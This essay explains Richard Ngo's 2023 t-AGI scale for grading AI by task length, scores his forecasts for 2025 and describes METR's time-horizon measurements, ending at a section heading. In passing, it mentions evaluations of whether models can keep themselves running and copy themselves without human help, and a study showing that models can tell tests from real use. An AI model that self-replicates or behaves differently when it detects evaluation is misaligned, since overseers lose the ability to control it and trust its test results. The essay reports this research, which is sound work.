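# Richard Ngo's t-AGI framework and his AGI safety career advice of May 2023

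## What t-AGI means

In May 2023, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher on OpenAI's governance team, published two posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites popular with people who worry about the risks of advanced AI. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he advised newcomers on how to find useful work on those risks. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he proposed grading AI systems by comparing them with human experts who have limited time to work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Ngo called his graded version t-AGI, where t is the time the experts get.

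Ngo came to governance from technical work. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him for its podcast shortly before ChatGPT came out, he was a research engineer on DeepMind's AGI safety team and then began a Cambridge doctorate on the philosophy of machine learning. He left the doctorate after a year, in 2021, to join OpenAI, 80,000 Hours says. He later resigned and now works independently, according to the podcast Manifold.

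The career advice came out before the t-AGI post. The EA Forum copy of the advice is dated 2 May 2023 and the Alignment Forum copy 1 May. The Memo (2023), a newsletter on AI, dates the t-AGI post to 4 May. Ngo wrote that he had formulated the t-AGI idea two years earlier and never shared it widely.

Ngo argued that a yes-or-no threshold for AGI becomes less useful as AI gets closer to it. The debate in 2023 supports him, because people used the term so differently that saying whether a system was AGI conveyed little information. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine prominent definitions. It cites some experts who expected AI to outperform people broadly within about a decade, and others who held that the language models of the day already were AGIs.

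### The definition and the ladder

A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task.

"Most cognitive tasks" excludes manual labour and allows the system to fail at a minority of mental work. Ngo didn't list the tasks or say how to weight them, and several later objections stem from this. "Most human experts" sets the bar near the median expert. When a commenter asked whether a system had to reach the 50th or the 99th percentile, and on how many benchmarks, another replied that the definition seems to set both thresholds at 50%.

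The time limit t applies only to the human. In the discussion under the post, Ngo insisted that he was comparing what an AI can do, however long it runs, with what people can do within t.

He illustrated the scale with six rungs.

| Time the human gets | Examples of what the system must do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer a trivia question; predict what happens if you push a string |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text; blur an image in Photoshop |
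| 1 hour | Sit an exam; diagnose a patient |
| 1 day | Review a scientific paper; develop a new app |
| 1 month | Found a startup; write an operating system |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

In May 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He also listed forecasts for the end of 2025, based mostly on intuition and partly on the framework.

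The definition and the ladder do not quite match. Taken literally, the definition keeps the tasks fixed and changes only the humans' deadline. This makes the levels consistent, because people do better with more time, so a system that beats experts who had a day also beats experts who had a minute. But it also makes the shortest deadlines nearly worthless as tests. No programmer can write an app in one second, so any half-working attempt by a machine would win. The ladder instead lists tasks that take a person roughly the stated time. With tasks chosen that way, the definition doesn't rule out a system that manages most day-long tasks but fails most minute-long ones.

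Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who debated the post with Ngo in the comments, used a third version that closes this gap. In his version, a system has reached length X when it can do pretty much all relevant intellectual tasks of length X or less. This is probably the most useful of the three, though "pretty much all" is much stricter than "most".

The framework also needs a convention for counting time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) count a month as 167 working hours in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper in which the evaluation organisation METR turned the idea into a measurement. A calendar month is more than four times as long. In a quick calculation in the comments, Ngo put a day at 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. These differences matter little on a scale that runs from a second to a year, until someone tries to estimate when AI will reach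 a particular duration.

Ngo deliberately left out a major variable, how much computing power the AI may use, which depends on how many copies run and for how long. He thought a principled version would ask what fraction of the world's computing power a task needs. He did not pursue this because he expected the main obstacle to be whether a system can do the task at all. Once it can, he thought, it will almost always need only a negligible share.

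Ngo chose experts over laypeople because laypeople have so little experience of most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess or coding mostly means beating people who have hardly tried it. He doubted that the exact threshold for an expert would make much difference. Later evidence goes against him, at least on the question of which experts to count. Kwa and colleagues compared how long people took over repairs to METR's own software and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain the code. At that rate, a repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes would take a contractor between fifty minutes and three hours. Both are experts by any ordinary standard, so a system that completes the repair can be assigned a very different t depending on which of them it is compared with.

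Ngo expected that, for any t, the first 100t-AGIs would be far better than any human at tasks of length t. For example, the first system to match experts on 100-minute tasks would be far better than anyone at one-minute tasks. To describe systems that surpass any single person, he added a second variable, n. A (t,n)-AGI outperforms any group of n people working together on a task for time t. Ngo typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity cooperating for a year.

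The (t,n)-AGI definition is stricter because it replaces "most experts" with "any group". A (1 hour, 1)-AGI has to beat every individual human over an hour, while a 1-hour AGI only has to beat most experts. As one commenter pointed out, nobody could test for a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, because eight billion people cannot collaborate on a task for a year. The definition still clarifies what Ngo means by "superintelligence", which other people use for anything from a brilliant scientist to a god.

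### Why longer tasks should be harder for AI

A time-based scale is useful only if time is a large part of what makes tasks hard for AI. Ngo briefly gave his reasons for thinking it is and called them intuitions.

Ngo put coherence over time first, meaning the ability to keep pursuing one goal sensibly through a long task. He wrote that humans still struggle with it, even though he assumed that evolution had strongly optimised them for it. One commenter doubted that our ancestors needed more than a day's coherence. Another replied that they had to plan months ahead where to live and hunt. The first answered that carrying an abstract project through several months is a different skill, which evolution has had only about 50,000 years to improve, so human weakness at it is poor evidence of how hard it is to build. This seems right, and it undermines Ngo's evolutionary argument, but not his other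 reasons, which concern how developers train neural networks.

One of these is drift. A language model learns from training data, and the longer it works on a task, the less its situation resembles anything in that data. Its own earlier steps, including mistakes, become part of what it has to work from. Early tests were consistent with this. In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute reported that two leading models completed 20 to 40% of its short tasks, which take a person less than an hour, and none of its long ones, which could take four to twenty hours. On the long tasks, the models made good initial plans but did too little to test their solutions or failed to correct early mistakes.

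Long tasks are also harder to train on. They take more real-world time, so developers gather less data. A network that practises one-minute tasks gets sixty results in the hour that a single one-hour task takes. Training on long tasks also requires much more computing power, a point for which Ngo cited the 2020 draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. He added that current network designs might be bad at long tasks, but put little weight on this because he expected fixes.

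Kokotajlo disputed the argument from computing power. He expected that developers could train mostly on short tasks, with a bit of fine-tuning on longer ones. He estimated that training an AGI would take something like 10^29 operations, and thought Cotra and others had in mind something like 10^36, which is ten million times more. If Kokotajlo is right, competence at long tasks follows soon after competence at short ones, which is why he and Ngo also disagreed about how fast t would grow.

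Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing human time as a yardstick for AI, and add that Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith had discussed similar concepts in 2020, Cotra in her report and Carlsmith in one on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain. Cotra's model uses the length of the tasks a network must learn to estimate the cost of training it. Ngo used task length to describe the finished system, which anybody can test without knowing how its developers trained it.

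### Hard cases

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that some tasks take an expert one second only because of years of earlier learning. The string theorist Edward Witten could give one-second answers to many questions far beyond any AI of 2023, because he had spent years building up the relevant intuitions. A chess grandmaster does something similar when glancing at a board. Byrnes suggested also requiring that the human start the task knowing only things that appear many times on the internet.

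Byrnes also proposed another measure, adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Newport asks how many months it would take to train a smart recent graduate to do a given piece of work. For language models, Byrnes would replace the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet. Ngo thought this was a poor metric, because a graduate could do many things without training that the AI of the day could not, such as finishing a long video game or spending a month planning an event. As for Witten, most human knowledge is on the internet, so one would have to cherry-pick the questions.

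Byrnes gave a better example from his own career, when he helped design a new type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of puzzling over it, he had developed concepts specific to that device, and if a colleague suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could start listing the consequences at once. He argued that the impressive part was the month spent developing those concepts, not the second spent answering. Ngo agreed and said that his framework already accounts for that month, because original lidar research that takes a person a month is a one-month task and requires a 1-month AGI. Quizzing an AI on the particular questions that one expert has just been studying is an unfair comparison, and if the quiz covers lidar in general, GPT-4 will know things that the expert does not.

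Byrnes then proposed that Witten himself pose a question that no AI had any chance of answering, arguing that choosing where to explore is an important human ability in its own right. Ngo replied that an AI could equally pose a question that no human could answer in one second. Byrnes called the time limit cheating, and Ngo answered that it was the whole point.

The remaining disagreement was about AI, not the definition. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original lidar research might each take a person a month. Byrnes thought AI could soon do the first, but that the second was "forever beyond" language models without new algorithms. Ngo conceded that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, and claimed only that it would master them closer together than one would expect without his framework. This claim is much weaker than the ladder first suggests, and hard to refute.

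Ngo makes the stronger case on the definition, but Byrnes's extra condition turned out to be close to what a workable test needs. Kwa and colleagues timed people who knew their field but had no context specific to the task. When the same researchers tested AI agents on METR's own code, the agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. They performed like capable outsiders without the equivalent of Byrnes's month with the lidar.

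Another commenter questioned Ngo's claim that a 1-year AGI would beat humans at basically everything, since it takes longer than a year to become a surgeon or to learn higher mathematics from scratch. An AI that could do every existing profession but could not learn new ones as they arose would still leave people a place in the economy. Part of the answer is that Ngo listed becoming proficient in a new field as a one-month task, so a system that cannot learn would fail well before the one-year level. But mastery takes more than proficiency, and years of training can't be divided into independent lessons, because what a surgeon learns in her fifth year depends on how the first four have changed her.

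Byrnes returned to this theme in 2026, in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He argued that no system of notes handed to a 15-year-old can substitute for the twenty years in which she grows into a world expert. For the same reason, he argued, a longer context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) cannot substitute for changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers regard the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep building on past knowledge, as a big roadblock. A commenter under Byrnes's post replied by citing recent work by the company Sakana, whose method turns a document into an instant small update to a model's weights. Byrnes called such ideas cool but thought they fell short of learning in his sense, which includes wholly new ways of conceptualising the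 world. He left open whether some other set-up might give language models what they lack. He, too, ends up with a scale of time. He allows that a future language model might reproduce what a sealed-off group of geniuses could do in one minute, but argues that it could not reproduce what they would do in a hundred years with a longer context window alone.

The definition is harder to apply to systems with uneven abilities. One reader asked how to classify a system that is a 1-second AGI at some tasks and a 1-day AGI at others. The person who answered said that t is the first length at which the system reaches expert level on most tasks, but admitted that "cognitive task" is ambiguous and that somebody should specify how to sample such tasks. Such uneven profiles are normal. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's results, notes that simple spatial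 reasoning and intuitive physics are hard for AI relative to the time they take people, while AI quickly does other tasks that would take people extremely long.

The majority rule produces a single number, but that number can depend on which tasks are sampled. A system might be expert at day-long tasks in one field but only at one-second tasks in another. It is a 1-day AGI if six in ten sampled tasks come from its strong field, and a 1-second AGI if four in ten do. The problem mostly goes away within one field with an agreed set of tasks, and the same reader liked the concept for that use.

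Ngo thought projects that take people much longer than a year, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, almost always split into parts that people can complete without the full picture, even if the full picture often helps. A mathematically minded reader objected that finding the right way to split the problem is often the hard part. On this view, average undergraduate reasoning at enormous speed might amount to a 1-year mathematician, but not a 50-year one. The history of the theorem favours the objection. Andrew Wiles worked on his proof for about seven years, and he could begin only because Gerhard Frey and Ken Ribet had tied the theorem to a conjecture about elliptic curves, a link that mathematicians had long missed.

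Ngo would have to argue that working out how to split the problem is itself a task, and that if a person could do it within a year, a 1-year AGI could too. That argument covers a great deal of work, but not ideas that come only to someone who has spent a decade on a problem. We can't tell from the definition how many great results depend on such ideas.

### Two other ways of grading AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI overall, though Competent at some tasks such as short essays and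 simple coding.

Ngo's scale holds the human percentile near the middle and varies the time allowed, while "Levels of AGI" varies the percentile and sets no time limit. It therefore avoids the arguments over Witten's one second and over splitting up Fermat's last theorem. It also deals with learning more directly, by making the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. It handles uneven ability by asking developers to publish the mixture of levels alongside the overall rating. But that rating still depends on "most cognitive tasks", which raises the same problem of how to sample tasks. Without time limits, the scheme also can't directly record that a system writes excellent functions but loses its way in a month-long project.

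*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores a system separately on ten cognitive abilities. It handles uneven ability best, because a weak spot stays visible in the profile whatever the total. Long-term memory storage is one of the ten abilities, so a system that cannot retain what it learns loses marks. The standard is not an expert, so the definition does not cover a string theorist's private intuitions. It also does not cover long projects, so someone who wants to know whether a system can be left alone with a job for a week has to guess from the ten scores.

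## The forecasts for the end of 2025 and how they turned out

Ngo wrote that the value of his framework was an empirical matter, and he published forecasts alongside it. He predicted ten things that neural networks would do by the end of 2025, and four that the best humans would still do better.

Ngo gave the ten forecasts a credence of more than 50%. Their deadline, the end of 2025, was 2.75 years after his original Twitter thread, so the thread dates from about the end of March 2023. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* he added that he mostly expected them to come true in closer to two years, or by spring 2025, but had allowed nine more months because other people would judge by different standards. He also said that he had used no information specific to OpenAI, his employer.

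Ngo gave each of the ten forecasts a probability of "more than 50%", which covers a wide range. If he thought each was barely more than 50% likely, he should have expected about five to come true. The total would then fall between three and seven almost 90% of the time if the forecasts were independent. The real spread is wider, because unexpectedly fast or slow progress would affect most of them together. If he thought each was 90% likely, he should have expected nine to come true. Either probability is consistent with what he wrote, so the number that came true is weak evidence about his judgement.

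Only the forecast about ten-minute computer tasks has a clear public ruling. The other verdicts in this table are this report's own judgements, based on the evidence, and a reasonable reader could disagree with several of them.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Human-level situational awareness | Not met, narrowly |
| Beats any human at writing effective multi-step plans | Undecidable as worded |
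| Does better than most peer reviewers | Undecidable, leaning towards met |
| Designs, codes and distributes whole apps, except the most complex | Met for simple apps |
| Beats any human on any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes | Not met |
| Writes award-winning short stories and publishable 50,000-word books | Stories met, books undecidable |
| Generates coherent five-minute films | Undecidable as worded |
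| Passes the ARC replication tests of 2023 | Undecidable |
| 5% of US adults report repeated romantic or sexual interactions with a chat AI, and 1% a strong attachment | 5% probably met, 1% undecidable |
| AIs cooperate on a complex task without multi-agent training | Met |
| Best humans still better at novels | Met |
| Best humans still better at plans lasting several days | Met |
| Best humans still better at scientific breakthroughs, though AI has proved at least one new theorem | Met |
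| Best humans still better at typical manual labour | Met |

### Office work, apps and plans

The ten-minute forecast failed because of the word "any". Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events, hosted a market on it. *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* invited counterexamples, counted nearly every Manifold user as a typical white-collar worker, and resolved NO on 17 January 2026. Under those rules, a single ordinary task could prove the forecast wrong. One trader offered a task from that same day, adding an auto-save to some table filters in a codebase the trader knew, and the market's creator agreed that it would count.

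Another trader pointed to METR's results from August 2024, when leading models completed about half of a set of tasks that take people 4 to 15 minutes. The trader noted that this was an average, while the market was about the worst case. In Manifold's market *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, which stood at 41% in September 2024, someone observed that a few tasks make the standard impossible to meet, such as typing your best guess at where the US president is.

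The failure therefore does little to undermine the t-AGI framework. Ngo's forecast was much more demanding than his definition, which only requires a 10-minute AGI to beat most experts at most tasks. A system could meet that definition and still fail at an awkward task that makes the forecast wrong.

Ngo did better on apps. By late 2025 a person with no programming experience could describe a simple app to a service such as Replit or Lovable, get working code, and publish the app online with a click or two. That satisfies an ordinary reading of "design, code and distribute", provided that an AI following a plain-English request still counts as working "autonomously". Nathan Young, who wrote markets on several of the forecasts, set stricter criteria. In Manifold's *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps*, the AI had to write at least 99% of the code, people could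 do no more than a tenth of the other work, and the app needed real customers, for example 100,000 users or 10,000 people paying a dollar each. Apps that went viral only because an AI had made them did not count. The market stood at 29% in November 2025. Young's version is a better test of whether the apps are any good, but it also depends on marketing and luck, and Ngo had said nothing about customers.

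Ngo added three clarifications to the forecast about plans because it caused so much argument on Twitter. He said that writing a plan down doesn't get you very far, since the best plans are often of the form "try X, see what happens, iterate". He meant that AI would beat any one person across many fields, not the best person in each. His example was that, averaged over all the businesses that hire the consultancy McKinsey, AI would write better business plans than any individual could.

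This makes the forecast much easier to meet than it first sounds. A retail specialist might write better plans for shops than the AI, but would also have to write plans for mines and hospitals. The closest evidence comes from GDPval, OpenAI's set of work assignments from 44 occupations. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's in about 71% of comparisons. However, few of those assignments were plans, and the graders judged the documents without seeing the results of acting on them. A fair test would have to carry out rival plans in comparable firms, which is expensive and slow.

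### Peer review, stories and films

Jacob Pfau's market on peer review came closest to testing what Ngo meant, because Pfau proposed to settle it by asking him. Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* compares AI with the median reviewer at a recent ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Pfau separated two abilities, writing reviews that people prefer and catching important errors, and would resolve the market at 50% if Ngo thought AI had only one of them. Ngo had suggested that senior organisers could rate anonymised reviews for helpfulness, or that researchers could test whether an AI's review or a human's makes a known flaw easier to find.

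When a trader cited a preprint from August 2024 as grounds for resolving YES, Pfau called it strong evidence but said it did not show AI catching more mistakes. A critic argued that most of the value of peer review comes from the few papers with a serious hidden flaw. A bomb detector that always reports "no bomb" is almost always right but useless. Pfau accepted that this might be the more important question, but thought Ngo had asked a simpler one, about reviewers as they are. That is a low bar. From skimming reviews of rejected ICLR papers, Pfau estimated that more than a tenth made no substantial comment on the paper's content. Traders put the chance of YES at 73% in August 2025, which seems about right.

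In 2023 Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, entered an AI-written story in a science fiction competition in Jiangsu province, and it won a second prize. Ngo didn't specify how prestigious the award had to be, so this is enough for the short-story half of the forecast, although Shen prompted the model many times and chose what to submit.

The evidence from a better-known prize is less clear. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, ran its detector on past regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Its *AI is writing prize winning fiction* (2026) reports that the detector classified 88% of the 2025 overall winner as AI-written, though a detector's output is not proof. In May 2026 readers accused one of that year's regional winners of using AI, which the writer denied. The Commonwealth Foundation looked at drafts, notes and time-stamped documents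 and accepted the writers' word that they had not used AI, according to Slashdot's *Short Story Accused of Being AI-written Goes on to Win*. Sigrid Rausing, who publishes the magazine Granta, had said that "perhaps we never will know", as quoted in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). Forecasts about AI winning prizes will continue to be hard to settle, because the writers know best whether they used AI and have a strong reason to deny it.

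Anyone can publish a book online, so "publishable" is hardly a test. If it means a commercial publisher would want the book on its merits, the evidence is weak. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* cites *Death of an Author*, a 2023 novella that ChatGPT supposedly wrote more than 95% of and that New Scientist called "not awful". A novella is normally shorter than the 50,000 words Ngo specified.

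Ngo first predicted films of 20 minutes, then cut this to five, and said he had been going back and forth. AI films of that length existed by the deadline. Runway, which makes video-generation software, received 6,000 entries for its 2025 festival of AI films, up from 300 in 2023, according to Short of the Week's *Impressions 3rd AI Film Festival*. The filmmaker Hooroo Jackson premiered a fully AI-generated animated feature in November 2025.

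But people made these films coherent, by choosing shots and cutting them together, because video models still worked in short pieces. Elmoghany (2025), in *A Survey on Long Video Storytelling Generation*, describes methods that generate key images first and then the motion between them, and these reach about a minute. As late as February 2026, Count Bayesie's *Building an AI Director for Continuous Video Generation* found that Wan 2.2, an openly available model, usually lost coherence after about five seconds. Even for his next film, in February 2026, Jackson estimated that AI agents had made only 15 to 20% of the cuts. Ngo was right by a wide margin if "generate" covers only the pictures, but he was probably wrong if the neural network also has to make the film coherent.

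### Self-knowledge, company and cooperation

Ngo used "situational awareness" to mean that a model understands that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world. Models of 2025 could explain neural networks better than most people can, but were less reliable at applying this knowledge to themselves. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a simple human baseline scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That spring, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and the model told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Later models may have closed the gap by December, but the measured evidence puts models slightly below the human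 level.

The Alignment Research Center had tests of whether a model could keep itself running and copy itself without human help. These tests have no clear result because the center's evaluations team, which became METR, moved on to other tests.

The romance forecast is the only one that Ngo stated as a share of the population, and a survey came close to measuring it. *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), from the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University, reported that 19% of American adults in its sample had chatted with an AI that simulates a romantic partner. Ngo's forecast required more than one interaction, so it holds if about a quarter of those people did so again. His forecast that 1% would have a strong emotional attachment is harder to check. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment to it. This is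 far below 1%, but it counts signs in one week's messages to one company's product, whereas Ngo's forecast was about what adults would report from their whole experience.

An example of the forecast cooperation appeared within days of the thread. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) had a language model play 25 characters in a simulated town and gave one of them the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters spread the invitations among themselves, and five turned up at the right time. The AI Village, a public experiment in which several models share a group chat and each has its own computer, is a better example, since a party is not a complex task. In spring 2025 its agents had to raise money for charity. They picked a charity, divided up the work and raised about $2,000. Outsiders can't check what training the companies had given these models, but cooperation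 of this sort was common enough by 2025 that the forecast seems to have been right.

### What the best humans could still do better

All four exceptions still held at the end of 2025. No AI had written a novel as good as the best human ones. Robots were even further behind. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned for remote human operators to guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

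Agents also remained poor at plans lasting several days. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which that year's agents are impressive in theory but unreliable in practice. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group judged this broadly accurate, though it said coding agents may have been slightly better than it expected. The creator of a Manifold market about 2026 still wanted future agents to avoid the "egregious errors related to memory" that agents in the AI Village regularly made.

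Ngo qualified his exception for science by predicting that neural networks would have proved at least one new theorem. Traders on Manifold disagreed about what would count. The market *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* stood at 38% in April 2025, although participants had already pointed to faster sorting routines that a neural network found in 2023. One participant thought those unimpressive, and others replied that excluding them would be moving the goalposts. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method, which dated from 1969. That is a new mathematical result, so the prediction came true unless the human-built search around the model disqualifies it. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep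 Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). But Olympiad problems already have solutions, and the best mathematicians were still far better at finding new theorems.

Their lead narrowed the following year. In mid-January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer AI had solved dozens of lesser-known problems, and she decided that her forecast had been wrong. On a closer look, she found the case more ambiguous, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

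The human advantage in multi-day plans has narrowed too, since agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The change is less clear for novels, and AI has progressed far less in manual labour than in mathematics. Kokotajlo had replied to Ngo's post in 2023 that everything on the list of exceptions would be doable by the end of 2027, except perhaps manual labour, which might take another year or two. So far his forecast looks more accurate than people thought at the time.

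### Too high in 2025, too low in 2026

Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year, found in *2025 in AI predictions* that nine of the twelve predictions about 2025 she evaluated had overestimated progress. The sample is small, and she warned of a selection effect, because people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect striking things. Ten months later Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts and came to the opposite conclusion. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

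These findings are compatible, partly because Taylor collected bold public statements while Todd included surveys of people with no reason to be bold. The dates matter as much, because Taylor scored predictions that had to come true by the end of 2025, so a prediction that was merely too early counted as wrong. One forecast was that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but the best model had reached 37.2%. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, during 2025, and none did. Todd's scoring ran to October 2026, by which time some forecasts were proving too cautious. In mid-January Cotra had predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete in 2026, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that by early March her forecast already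 seemed clearly too low. Todd suggests that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, one should expect it in six to eighteen months.

Accuracy also depended on what people were forecasting. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. The AI Futures Project first estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who run the comparison, raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. This pace is slower than they had expected but much faster than most people had.

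### How the wording decided the results

Ngo's list contains both kinds of error, but its wording obscures much of the error. The forecasts that came closest to being settled either named a share of the population that a survey could measure, as with romance, or made a claim so sweeping that one counterexample could refute it, as with ten-minute tasks. The rest depend on words such as "effective", "publishable" and "coherent", or on comparisons that nobody had the money or the motive to carry out.

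Those who tried to fix this had to either change the question or rely on Ngo to judge his own forecast. Young's thresholds for apps made the question answerable, but a NO would not have shown that Ngo was wrong. Pfau kept Ngo's meaning by promising to ask him, so the market depended on his later opinion.

Pfau also ran a Manifold market, *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, on when a single AI would manage more than half of a list of tasks he cared about. It resolved YES in November 2025, two months before the market on all ten-minute computer tasks resolved NO.

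## From t-AGI to measured time horizons

Ngo's forecasts were hard to score because nobody had fixed in advance which tasks to use, whom to compare the AI with or what counted as success. METR specified all three when it turned his idea into a measurement. In METR's paper, first released in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

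"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also borrows one of Ngo's time thresholds. It forecasts when AI will reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, partly because Ngo had written that a 1-month AGI would beat people at work as valuable as founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The paper also argues that a new employee takes about a month to settle in and start being useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the context a job requires.

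### How METR measures a horizon

METR started with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a programmer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, working from examples alone, takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours.

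METR then hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks METR had no usable timings, so its researchers estimated the length.

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Where a task had a sliding score, METR set the pass mark at human performance, so that every attempt ended as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted this formula:

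p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), converts any number into a probability. Fitting means finding the values of h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. With a larger β, the probability of success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

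The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found it was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Suppose it is five times shorter and a model's 50% horizon is 100 minutes. The model would complete 80% of 20-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetrical, 20% of 500-minute tasks.

Between 2019 and early 2025 the 50% horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this trend more than the horizon of any one model, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that models will reach a one-month horizon around mid-2029, or as early as 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues.

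They also read a sample of failed attempts, and what they found gives some support to Ngo's view that coherence over time was a major obstacle. In 12 of its 31 failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, although it gave up too early in 16. The comparison is rough, since o1's failures were on harder tasks.

### A one-month horizon is not a 1-month AGI

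| | t-AGI | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Mostly software tasks that a program can score |
| Standard | Better than most experts who have time t | Reaches a fixed pass mark half the time |
| The human's background | An expert, with no rule about prior context | An expert in the field who is new to the task |

Kwa and colleagues warn that their forecast is for a one-month horizon on software tasks, not for 1-month AGI, because they tested only software and research tasks. They add that such a system might still be generally capable, since AI has tended to improve in different areas together. METR is more cautious on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span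 several orders of magnitude. One model could therefore have a horizon of a week in one kind of work and a few minutes in another.

Succeeding half the time is closer to beating most experts than it sounds. Excluding the very short tasks, METR's professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so they failed about half the time too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%.

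A 50% horizon describes average performance, and a model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to delegate a two-hour job would therefore learn more from knowing which kinds of job the model handles than from its average success rate.

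METR also had to decide what makes a task long. It counts solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one problem. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Ngo's definition has no such rule, but one would have helped in his argument with Steven Byrnes over how soon AI could match a person's month-long summary of a 10,000-page book. If a team could divide up the chapters and lose nothing, the task is much shorter under METR's rule, which fits Byrnes's view that AI could manage it soon. If a good summary depends on connections across the whole book, as Ngo maintained, the task is still long. The rule also fits Ngo's claim that a 1-year AGI could do basically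 everything, because he expected people could nearly always split longer projects into parts.

### Ngo and Kokotajlo on how fast t would grow

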